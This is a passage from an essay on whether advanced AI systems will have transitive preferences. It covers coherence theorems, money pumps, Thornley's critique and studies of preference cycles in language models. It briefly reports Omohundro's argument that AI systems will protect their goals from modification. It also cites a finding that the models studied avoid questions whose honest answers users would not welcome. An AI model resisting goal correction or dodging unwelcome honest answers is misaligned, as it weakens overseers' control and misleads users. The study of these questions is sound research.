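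Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that humans may be unable to find a powerful machine's remaining mistakes, in which case we might do best to treat it as coherent. This is reasonable advice for predicting the machine's behaviour. But if humans can't find its mistakes, the pressure on it to become coherent is also weaker, because only other AI systems could exploit a cycle that no human can find.

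Removing a cycle also has drawbacks. Suppose an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A designs a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose it prefers A to C instead of C to A. It will then pay to replace C with A. Bales observes that the original system would see this as paying to make things worse, assuming it cares about which outcome occurs and not who causes it. If the successor acts on that preference for years, the original could easily lose more than the few cents a trader would have taken from it.

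Omohundro expects AI systems to protect their goals from modification, because a system that changed its goals even slightly might behave very badly from its current perspective. A system with cyclic preferences would have to make such a change to become rational in Omohundro's sense. The argument assumes that the system already has a utility function to protect, so we can't infer from it whether a system without one would want to acquire one.

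According to AI Impacts, the risk of loss will change an agent only if the agent can detect the cycle, faces a large enough chance of loss to make fixing the cycle a priority, and can alter its own preferences. The agent must also see the loss as a reason to change. It might not, since it approved of every trade and could conclude that the money was well spent. AI Impacts concludes that there is some pressure toward coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

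Developers could apply more pressure themselves. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training models toward internal consistency, in part by using a condition from economics that choices within a budget must meet to fit some utility function. It acknowledges that a consistent model could still have a terrible utility function, so developers would need other training signals as well. Such training would not require anyone to exploit the model first. But developers who wanted the model to have comparative values would have to make sure the training removed only its mistakes.

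## Do coherence theorems apply to cyclic values? Thornley's challenge

Many writers on AI safety support the prediction that advanced AI systems will have consistent preferences with mathematical results that they call coherence theorems. Their argument has two premises:

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
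2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.

If both claims are true, we can represent sufficiently advanced systems as maximising expected utility. No utility function can represent cyclic preferences, so such systems would not have them.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the first premise is false because no such theorem exists. Arbital, for example, describes coherence theorems as showing that an agent must be executing dominated strategies if its behaviour doesn't fit a consistent preference ordering. Thornley found that most of the theorems people cite don't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do, but they don't constrain preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. People still use the argument. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to mathematicians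 as the classical coherence theorem, and adds that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle.

### Where the theorems assume transitivity

Transitivity is the second of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Their theorem therefore implies that an agent with cyclic preferences doesn't maximise expected utility, but not that the agent loses anything by it. The same is true of L. J. Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, because its first axiom is that those preferences are complete and transitive. Fishburn later weakened this axiom.

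Dutch book arguments show that if an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, someone can offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But these arguments don't constrain preferences between outcomes, so an agent whose degrees of belief obey those laws could still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The best candidate is the complete class theorem, which goes back to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether a patient is ill and can follow one of four rules:

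| Rule | Loss if the patient is ill | Loss if the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat at once | 1 | 5 |
| Test once, then decide | 2 | 2 |
| Test twice, then decide | 3 | 3 |
| Do nothing | 8 | 0 |

Testing once dominates testing twice because its loss is lower in both cases, so testing twice is never best. No rule dominates any of the other three, and each minimises the expected loss for some probability of illness. Doing nothing is best below 25%, testing once between 25% and 75%, and treating at once above 75%.

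The theorem generalises this to every undominated rule, which, under certain conditions, minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains the proof geometrically. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its loss in each state, and choosing between rules at random fills in the space between the points. Through any undominated point, one can draw a line (or a hyperplane, if there are more than two states) that touches the filled-in set without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the probabilities. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) adds that, outside the finite case, an undominated rule may be only a limit of rules that minimise expected loss.

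The proof can't start without the numbers in the table. Thornley explains that if preferences are incomplete, there is no utility function to supply the coordinates, so there is no hyperplane and therefore there are no probabilities. The same applies to cyclic preferences. If the doctor's preferences between the possible results for an ill patient form a cycle, no numbers in the first column can represent them.

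A cycle also undermines the idea of a dominated strategy. Suppose three rules lead to A, B and C respectively, whatever the patient's condition. If the doctor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each rule is dominated by another. When choosing from all three, the doctor can't avoid a dominated strategy, so the second premise of the argument already assumes that advanced systems won't have such preferences or won't face such a choice. Rohin Shah, who discussed the argument with Thornley, also said it isn't clear what a dominated strategy would be for an agent with intransitive preferences.

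Economists can test choices for cycles using Afriat's theorem. Its condition, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, forbids certain cycles in the preferences that choices reveal. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using this condition in training AI models. But a model's failure to meet it doesn't by itself show that the model's choices are mistakes.

### When a goal can be a reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what reinforcement learning researchers call the reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what goals must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a reward which depends only on the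 latest step can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies five axioms. The first four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. With all five, the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1.

The fifth axiom requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), the step's discount. Suppose two histories have utilities of 10 and 5, and the new step has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0.9. The utilities become 10 and 5.5, so the difference falls from 5 to 4.5.

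Bowling and colleagues provide a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, so the proof is not in doubt. But they assume transitivity and defend it in one sentence, saying that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". They answer the objection that people often violate the axioms by distinguishing having a goal from how one behaves in pursuing it, and they presume that all goals can be expressed rationally. This reply is reasonable if Tversky's participants were making mistakes, but it doesn't address considered judgments like Temkin's.

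When a goal satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth, a reward can still express it if the reward may depend on the whole history. Each step's reward is then the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. This doesn't work for a cyclic goal, because no utility function represents it. Menu-relative values are different because an agent's observations could include the menu. Its preferences over histories could then be transitive, as in Voorhoeve's redescription of the medical case, but it might have the same incentive to change its menu.

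*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related point about completeness. If the reward hypothesis is true, designers can only encode goals without incomparable or incommensurable options. The paper recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

A reward that depends only on the latest step also can't always represent a transitive ordering. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give the example of an agent that moves between two states and can take action 1 or action 2 in each. Its task is to take different actions in the two states, in either arrangement. This divides the four possible policies into two good ones and two bad ones, which is a transitive ordering.

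If both good policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in the first state, because one good policy takes action 1 there and the other takes action 2. The same is true of the second state. Taking action 1 in both states is then optimal too, although it is one of the bad policies. For a similar reason, no reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where any direction will do. Abel and colleagues chose sets of good policies at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express.

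Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to their fifth axiom. Letting the state record the agent's earlier actions can repair this failure. Adding such a record wouldn't remove a cycle between whole histories, because these already include everything the agent did.

### Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences

Thornley is mainly concerned with completeness. He distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between two options, indifference and what he calls a preferential gap, by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when the egg comes with a dollar. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, so it can't be an expected utility maximiser. Benavoli and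 colleagues complain that developers align AI systems using data that doesn't record these gaps, because annotators generally have to pick one response and can't call the two incomparable.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against agents with gaps. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It might therefore swap A for B and then B for A−, although it could have kept A.

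The agent doesn't have to make either swap, though. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it previously turned down. Having turned down A, it won't take A−, so it keeps B. Since it doesn't prefer A− to B, keeping B doesn't go against its preferences.

Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. In the simplest case, it can take A now or turn A down and then choose between B and C:

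1. Suppose the agent turns down A. It could see what was coming, so it must not disprefer both B and C to A. Otherwise it would have taken A.
2. Suppose the policy now forces it to act against a preference. For example, it prefers A to B, so the policy rules out B and it has to take C, although it prefers B to C.
3. **It prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity it prefers A to C.**
4. It therefore disprefers both B and C to A, which contradicts step 1.

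The third step fails for an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can sensibly turn down A because it expects to get C, which it prefers. The policy then rules out B, because the agent prefers A to B. The agent therefore has to take C, even though it prefers B to C. There is no contradiction, because the agent doesn't disprefer C to A.

Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences therefore doesn't extend to cyclic ones. A cyclic agent could still adopt the policy, and in Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump it would then refuse every offer and keep A without paying. But at the last offer it would have to refuse C even though it prefers C to A. Refusing C would be resolute choice, which Gustafsson rejects. An agent with gaps and transitive strict preferences can follow the policy without resolute choice.

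The policy can even leave a cyclic agent with no permissible option. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it turns down all three and they then come back as its only options, the policy rules out each one, because the agent has already turned down something it prefers. If its strict preferences were transitive, the policy would permit at least one of the three, because the agent would prefer neither of the others to it.

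### Acyclic or transitive?

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that money pumps can supply the missing assumptions. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for each trade around the cycle. An agent with a preferential gap between two options won't object to swapping them in either direction, so a trader can use the gap to complete a pump. Adding the complete class theorem would give a coherence theorem.

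Thornley answered the second point with his policy. On the first, he objected that Yudkowsky had mistaken acyclicity for transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, there are four possibilities for A and C:

| A and C | Acyclic | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers C to A | No | No |
| Indifferent | Yes | No |
| Preferential gap | Yes | No |
| Prefers A to C | Yes | Yes |

A money pump around a cycle excludes only the first row of the table, but expected utility requires the last. Thornley's own proof also requires more than acyclicity. For example, an agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. If it turns down A, the policy rules out B, so the agent has to take C, which it likes less than B.

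Commenters tried to fill in the middle rows. For the second row, suppose the agent has C, pays a dollar for B, and then pays another for A. It is indifferent between A and C, so it trades A for C plus a dollar. It ends with C again, one dollar poorer. Thornley accepted that this money pump rules out the second row.

The third row is harder. An agent with a gap between A and C might choose C, then pay a penny for B and another for A, when it could have had A for free. Thornley replied that an agent that knows the offers will see that choosing C leads to A minus two pennies, so it will choose A at the start. The commenter then pointed out that the agent would even pay a penny for A at the start, though it would sometimes choose C over a free A if no trades followed. The agent therefore seems to be paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but denied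 that the strategy was dominated. He later became less sure that one should assume advanced AI systems know their future offers. Without that assumption, the money pump seems to work, and he allowed that there may be reason to expect transitivity after all.

Shah offered a short theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for switching from any state of the world to any other (a negative price means it would have to be paid to switch). Suppose also that no series of switches back to the starting state costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from state A to state B and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C back to A. Otherwise the three switches would make a money pump. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but not that it shows the agent must maximise expected utility. Shah acknowledged that having a price for every switch already assumes completeness, and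 that having fixed prices assumes that preferences don't change over time.

Gustafsson notes in a footnote that his money pumps for transitivity also assume completeness. Thornley concludes that if the case for completeness fails, the case for transitivity is also in doubt. Shah considers the missing assumptions a minor matter, because informal descriptions of theorems always leave some out. That would be fair if the assumptions were uncontroversial, but they are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

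None of this does much to defend cyclic values. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has no gap between any of the three, so it can't rely on gaps to avoid a money pump. The pumps described earlier apply to it directly, subject to their assumptions about foresight, resolute choice and menus. Thornley's critique therefore undercuts the argument against cyclic values from coherence theorems, but not the argument from money pumps.

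Some commenters objected that decision theory is only about behaviour, and that an agent following Thornley's policy behaves as if it has complete preferences. Thornley replied that predictions depend on what the preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it has wasted its money and has a reason to change, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it got what it wanted.

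### Two theorems that start elsewhere

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, give a coherence theorem that doesn't involve trades or adversaries. Their agent moves through a deterministic world in which only the final state has value. If the agent chooses optimally and ends in state X when it could have reached Y, then X must be worth at least as much as Y. If it also ends in Y from another starting point when it could have reached X, the two must be worth the same. Some policies are so inconsistent that they can be optimal only if every final state has the same value.

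A cycle has this effect on the states it contains. An agent that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A can be optimal only if

V(A) ≥ V(B) ≥ V(C) ≥ V(A)

which makes all three values equal. Wentworth and Lorell note that a similar result holds for nearly optimal policies. If each choice may fall short of the best by up to ε, any two values in this cycle can differ by at most 2ε.

The theorem improves on money pump arguments because it doesn't depend on whether anyone would exploit the agent. It also answers the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because it restricts values to the final state. But a commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asks whether the theorem assumes that the agent is trying to maximise utilities over outcomes. It does assume that each final state has one value, which someone with comparative values denies. It shows that no such assignment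 explains a cyclic agent's choices unless the agent is indifferent between everything in the cycle.

In the medical case, a doctor who follows Aggregate Relevant Claims helps the 10,000 when all three options are available, the billions when the dying person is beyond saving, and the one person when the only alternative is to help the billions. If final states differ only in who received help, these choices are optimal only if all three results are equally good, yet the doctor has a definite reason for each choice.

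*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* goes further and derives expected utility without assuming transitivity. Its theorem has two conditions. The first is that an agent's choice depends only on the list of lotteries over outcomes that it faces, which still allows it to choose in a cycle or take the whole menu into account. The second is that when an agent chooses a successor, it picks one that would bring about the same outcomes as it would in each situation, or at least the same overall chances of each outcome. Only expected utility maximisers meet both conditions.

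This result comes closest to what Thornley says is missing, although its second condition is about stability, not dominated strategies. Its first condition is also stronger than it looks, because when the agent chooses a successor, it sees only the overall chances of each outcome, not which menu each outcome would come from.

Suppose the doctor is choosing a successor who is equally likely to face a menu with all three options or one with only the 10,000 and the billions. A successor who shares the doctor's values would help the 10,000 when all three options are available and the billions when only two are. Another successor would do the reverse. Both give a 50% chance of helping each group, so the first condition doesn't let the doctor distinguish between them. Someone with menu-relative values would insist on knowing which successor was which. One could add the menu to the description of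 each outcome, but the theorem would then be about the redescribed outcomes.

### Pressure without a theorem

Bales also rejects the argument that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, but his objection to its mathematics is about continuity. He accepts that there are exploitability arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, the closest argument is about an agent that would never risk C for a chance of A instead of B, however small the risk. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a 0.001% risk. This may be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. Even this argument uses transitivity, to infer that A minus a penny is better than the gamble because A minus a penny is better than B and B is better than the gamble.

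Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model how an AI system behaves, though he doesn't argue for this in detail. He doubts that advanced systems will avoid every pump, partly because perfect consistency takes a lot of computation. More intelligence might even make consistency harder, since an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. He mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. He concludes only that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards expected utility, especially where exploitation is likely.

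Grace (2021) had already defended a claim of this kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She describes three ways the pressure could act: an agent could reform its own preferences, its makers could make it more coherent, or coherent agents could outcompete it. She was replying to Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. In her view, the relevant test is whether the agent's actual motives conflict, not whether an observer can find a function that fits its behaviour.

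Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by restricting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted this exact series of purchases. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

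This resembles the fireplace example, and it is a cycle if the assistant also prefers the original $5 membership to the one it ends up with. The pressure to change depends on the assistant treating the extra dollar as wasted. Grace says in a note that it isn't clear that an incoherent agent should want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that such agents often do. She adds that the pressure hasn't been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

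Grace expects reform to leave an agent much as it was but less conflicted. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red ball might settle on twelve. That is plausible because a range of numbers has a middle, but a cycle of three strict preferences does not.

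## Do language models' own preferences become transitive?

If the risk of exploitation pushes AI systems towards coherence, more capable systems should have fewer cycles in their preferences. Researchers have begun to test this on language models, using "preference" to mean a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model has any experiences.

The usual method is forced choice. Researchers show a model two options, labelled A and B, and ask it to pick one. They vary which option comes first because many models favour one position. They then check how often the choices among three options form a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

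In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They generally asked a model each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the pair. The chance that a model's preferences among three random outcomes would form a cycle fell sharply as models' general knowledge improved, and it was below 1% for the largest models. A utility function also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

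A rate below 1% is low, but 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so 1% of them would be about 207,000 cycles. Sampling triples at random is also a poor way to find comparative values. Tversky's and Temkin's cycles appear in series of options designed so that small differences add up. Five such options can contain at most five cyclic triples, too few to noticeably change the overall rate.

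Song and colleagues did test designed options, giving ten Llama models Tversky's gambles and two similar sets. They found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11 instances, all from versions trained to chat or follow instructions. But they printed the chances of winning as numbers, which Tversky had deliberately avoided. One of their two tests was whether a mixture of transitive rankings could produce the choices, and a model that chose at random would pass it.

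### Choosing a task and then doing it

In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the models' choices had no consequences for them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) required models to start on whichever task they chose. It tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

In one experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions and chose which question in each pair to answer. Of the 200 questions used, 180 were real ones from Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The other 20 were synthetic "leisure" questions, written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything. In another experiment, each model was given 720 pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, and began work on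 the task it chose from each pair. To save money, Wang and colleagues stopped the work after 300 tokens, without telling the models in advance.

More capable models had fewer cycles on the Quora questions. The correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. Six other capability measures gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82, so the result doesn't depend on that index.

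Part of this trend comes from position bias. If a model always picked the first option and the order was random, its choices would be random too, and a quarter of its triples would be cycles. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models that would pick their favoured position at least 76% of the time when two options were equally attractive. The Quora correlation weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. A correlation based only on the models' rank order weakened to −0.43, which is not statistically significant with so few models. On the GDPval tasks, removing seven strongly biased models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

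Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the question is whether someone could exploit the model. But nobody thinks the order in which a researcher lists two options makes one of them better, so the filtered results are more relevant to comparative value. Mazeika and colleagues handle position bias by averaging over both orders, which turns the answers of a model that always picks "A" into a tie. They present evidence that such a model is expressing indifference.

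More capable models also had stronger preferences, so fewer of their choices were close. Cycles may therefore have become rarer partly because these models made fewer random errors around a ranking that was already transitive.

### Improving one of the options

Another test starts with two options and makes one better. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, transitivity requires it to prefer A+ to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) builds 100 "ladders" from Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome, from least to most desirable. The paper compares every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and checks whether the win rate ever falls as the outcome improves.

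When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. But against other outcomes, the win rate rose or stayed level all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases, averaged over 16 models and settings. Larger models did not always do better, as the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
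| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the least capable model in Wang and colleagues' study, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

A ladder can fail the test without containing a cycle, so fewer than 40% of the comparisons may contain one. If one version beats a rival 95% of the time and the next version beats the same rival 90% of the time, the ladder fails, but the model still prefers both versions to the rival. Most failures were probably small, because a curve that never falls fitted the win rates closely. The test is therefore stronger evidence of uneven preferences than of cyclic ones.

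Reasoning before answering usually raised models' scores, though it lowered GLM-4.5's. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) also found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models complied more with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when they reasoned first. In Wang and colleagues' study, models that reasoned had much less position bias.

### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer a different explanation of the cycles that remain. They suggest that a model may contain several transitive orderings and answer from different ones at different times. Its combined choices can then form a cycle, as a group's majority votes can.

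The study tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. For two sets, the comparisons had correct answers: which of two cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. For the other two, the models judged which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The last set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

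Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ordering plus random noise could explain the choices. Suppose each item has a fixed score, and the model adds noise from the same distribution to every score before comparing them. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must then beat C at least 70% of the time. They measured how far the choices fell short of this requirement, then did the same for choices simulated from the single ordering that best fitted the data. The real shortfall was larger than noise could explain for nearly every model and task, and it remained when they held the wording and order of the options fixed.

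Such a shortfall can occur without a cycle, and it is consistent with the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. Then A beats B 84% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time. Chawla and colleagues' assumption requires the last figure to be at least 84%, but it is lower here even though the average utilities give a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues also found some majority cycles, which are stronger evidence against a single ranking. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

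To represent several orderings, they extended the Bradley-Terry model that developers use to train reward models:

P(i beats j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) ]

Here the model uses ordering *k* with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ it then chooses between the two items at random, with equal chance, and otherwise it compares their scores in that ordering, θᵢₖ and θⱼₖ. Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings. They fitted the formula to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the choices on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every pair. In most cases the formula predicted choices at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

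The number of orderings varied widely. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B effectively had one, which protected children and pregnant women, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had 4.9. Human answers had about 2.6. The most common human ordering, with a weight of 59%, resembled Gemma 4's, but another, with a weight of 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children. Newer models don't always have fewer orderings. On jokes, Gemma 4 had about three, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B had one.

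A language model's several orderings needn't represent several systems of values, although Chawla and colleagues describe the model as a "parliament of thoughts". DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Cities have only one correct ranking by population, so these differences reflect confusion. The same could be true of some moral orderings, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the orderings are real. In tests on artificial data, their method also became less reliable with five orderings, which is close to the number it found in some models.

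They compared the mixture only with single orderings, not with a model that allows cyclic preferences. Their results therefore show that a mixture can explain many of the cycles, but not that it explains them better than comparative values would. Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by asking a model for all three comparisons in one conversation, as they could ask a person in one sitting, and checking whether the cycles disappear.

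### Penalising incoherent answers

Developers could try to reduce cycles through training. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes measuring a model's incoherence and adding it to training as a penalty. This requires no human labels, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's answers are with each other.

For probabilities, the penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked that someone could make by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. A bettor can stake 50 cents against each at those odds and gain 10 cents whatever happens, so the penalty is 0.1. The penalty is zero exactly when the model's answers fit some probability distribution.

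For preferences, the model spends a budget at various prices. Suppose it has $10 each time and chooses as follows:

| Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Apples bought | Pears bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | 4 | 2 |
| $1 | $2 | 2 | 4 |

In each case, the model could have bought the other basket for $8. Its first choice suggests that it prefers the first basket, and its second suggests the opposite. The penalty is the smallest fraction by which the budgets used in these comparisons must shrink for the contradiction to disappear. Here they must shrink by 20%, so the penalty is 0.2.

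This penalty is zero whenever the choices fit some utility function. It can also be zero when they don't, if a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the budget. Andrews proves that the second case has probability zero if the prices are drawn independently at random from continuous ranges and the model always spends its whole budget. A third penalty applies to bets on uncertain events and is zero exactly when the choices maximise expected utility for some set of beliefs and some utility function that isn't risk-seeking.

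Andrews has not tried any of this in training. There may be little to gain from the simplest tests, because GPT-3.5 already scored above 0.997 out of 1 on budgets with two goods in a study he cites. He suggests using richer choices, keeping the model in one role for each batch of questions, and counting any change in its answers as a violation when only the wording has changed.

As Andrews stresses, coherence doesn't determine which objective a model pursues. A model that spent every budget on apples and one that spent every budget on pears would both have a penalty of zero.

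The budget test also assumes that a preference revealed in one menu holds in every other. Someone with menu-relative values can fail it without making a mistake. On Voorhoeve's view of medical aid, a doctor should help the 10,000 when saving the dying person is also an option, and the billions when it isn't. The test would treat these choices as contradictory, since both groups could be helped in each case. Training a model to avoid the contradiction would teach it to ignore the dying person's claim when they can be saved, or to count that claim when they can't.

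### A utility function that fits the model

A model's preferences can become more consistent without becoming better. Even a utility function that fits a model's choices perfectly describes what the model tends to choose, which may not be what people value. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues studied tended to avoid questions whose honest answers the user would not welcome.

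If people's considered values are cyclic, like Temkin's judgments about the Mere Addition Paradox, a model with transitive preferences must disagree with at least one of their judgments. A low cycle rate doesn't show whether that judgment was the right one to reject.

Forced choice between two options can't detect every kind of comparative value either. A model's pairwise choices could be transitive even if it would change its ranking of two options when a third was added. Researchers would have to offer the same options in menus of different sizes to detect this.

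### When models judge in place of people

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare responses. If those models have transitive preferences, cycles in human judgment may disappear from the training data before anyone trains a reward model. Even a pairwise preference function would then have no cycles to learn from. This is an inference that none of these studies tests.

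Some indirect evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data. The retrained model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%. Since no real people voted, any cycle in human preferences could carry over to the retrained model only if the simulation reproduced it.

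Cycles can also disappear from data that people did produce. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. More than 95% must come from a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, because the other two sources are too small to supply even 5%. That collection counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. The preferred comment always has the higher score, so these preferences can never form a cycle, whatever the voters thought.

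AI judges still produce cycles, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues found. Jahan and colleagues include transitivity among their checks of AI judges. But a judge's cycles may come from its errors or position bias, so they can't replace the cycles in people's values. A dataset could lose every human cycle and still contain many produced by AI judges.

Whether a model judge's labels reproduce a person's cyclic preferences depends largely on what developers ask it. A model with transitive preferences could still predict that a particular person would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Asking "Which response is better?" encourages the model to give its own ranking, whereas asking which response that person would choose allows it to reproduce the cycle. Researchers could find people whose cycles persist under repeated questioning, ask the model both questions about the same responses, and count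 how many of the cycles appear in its labels.
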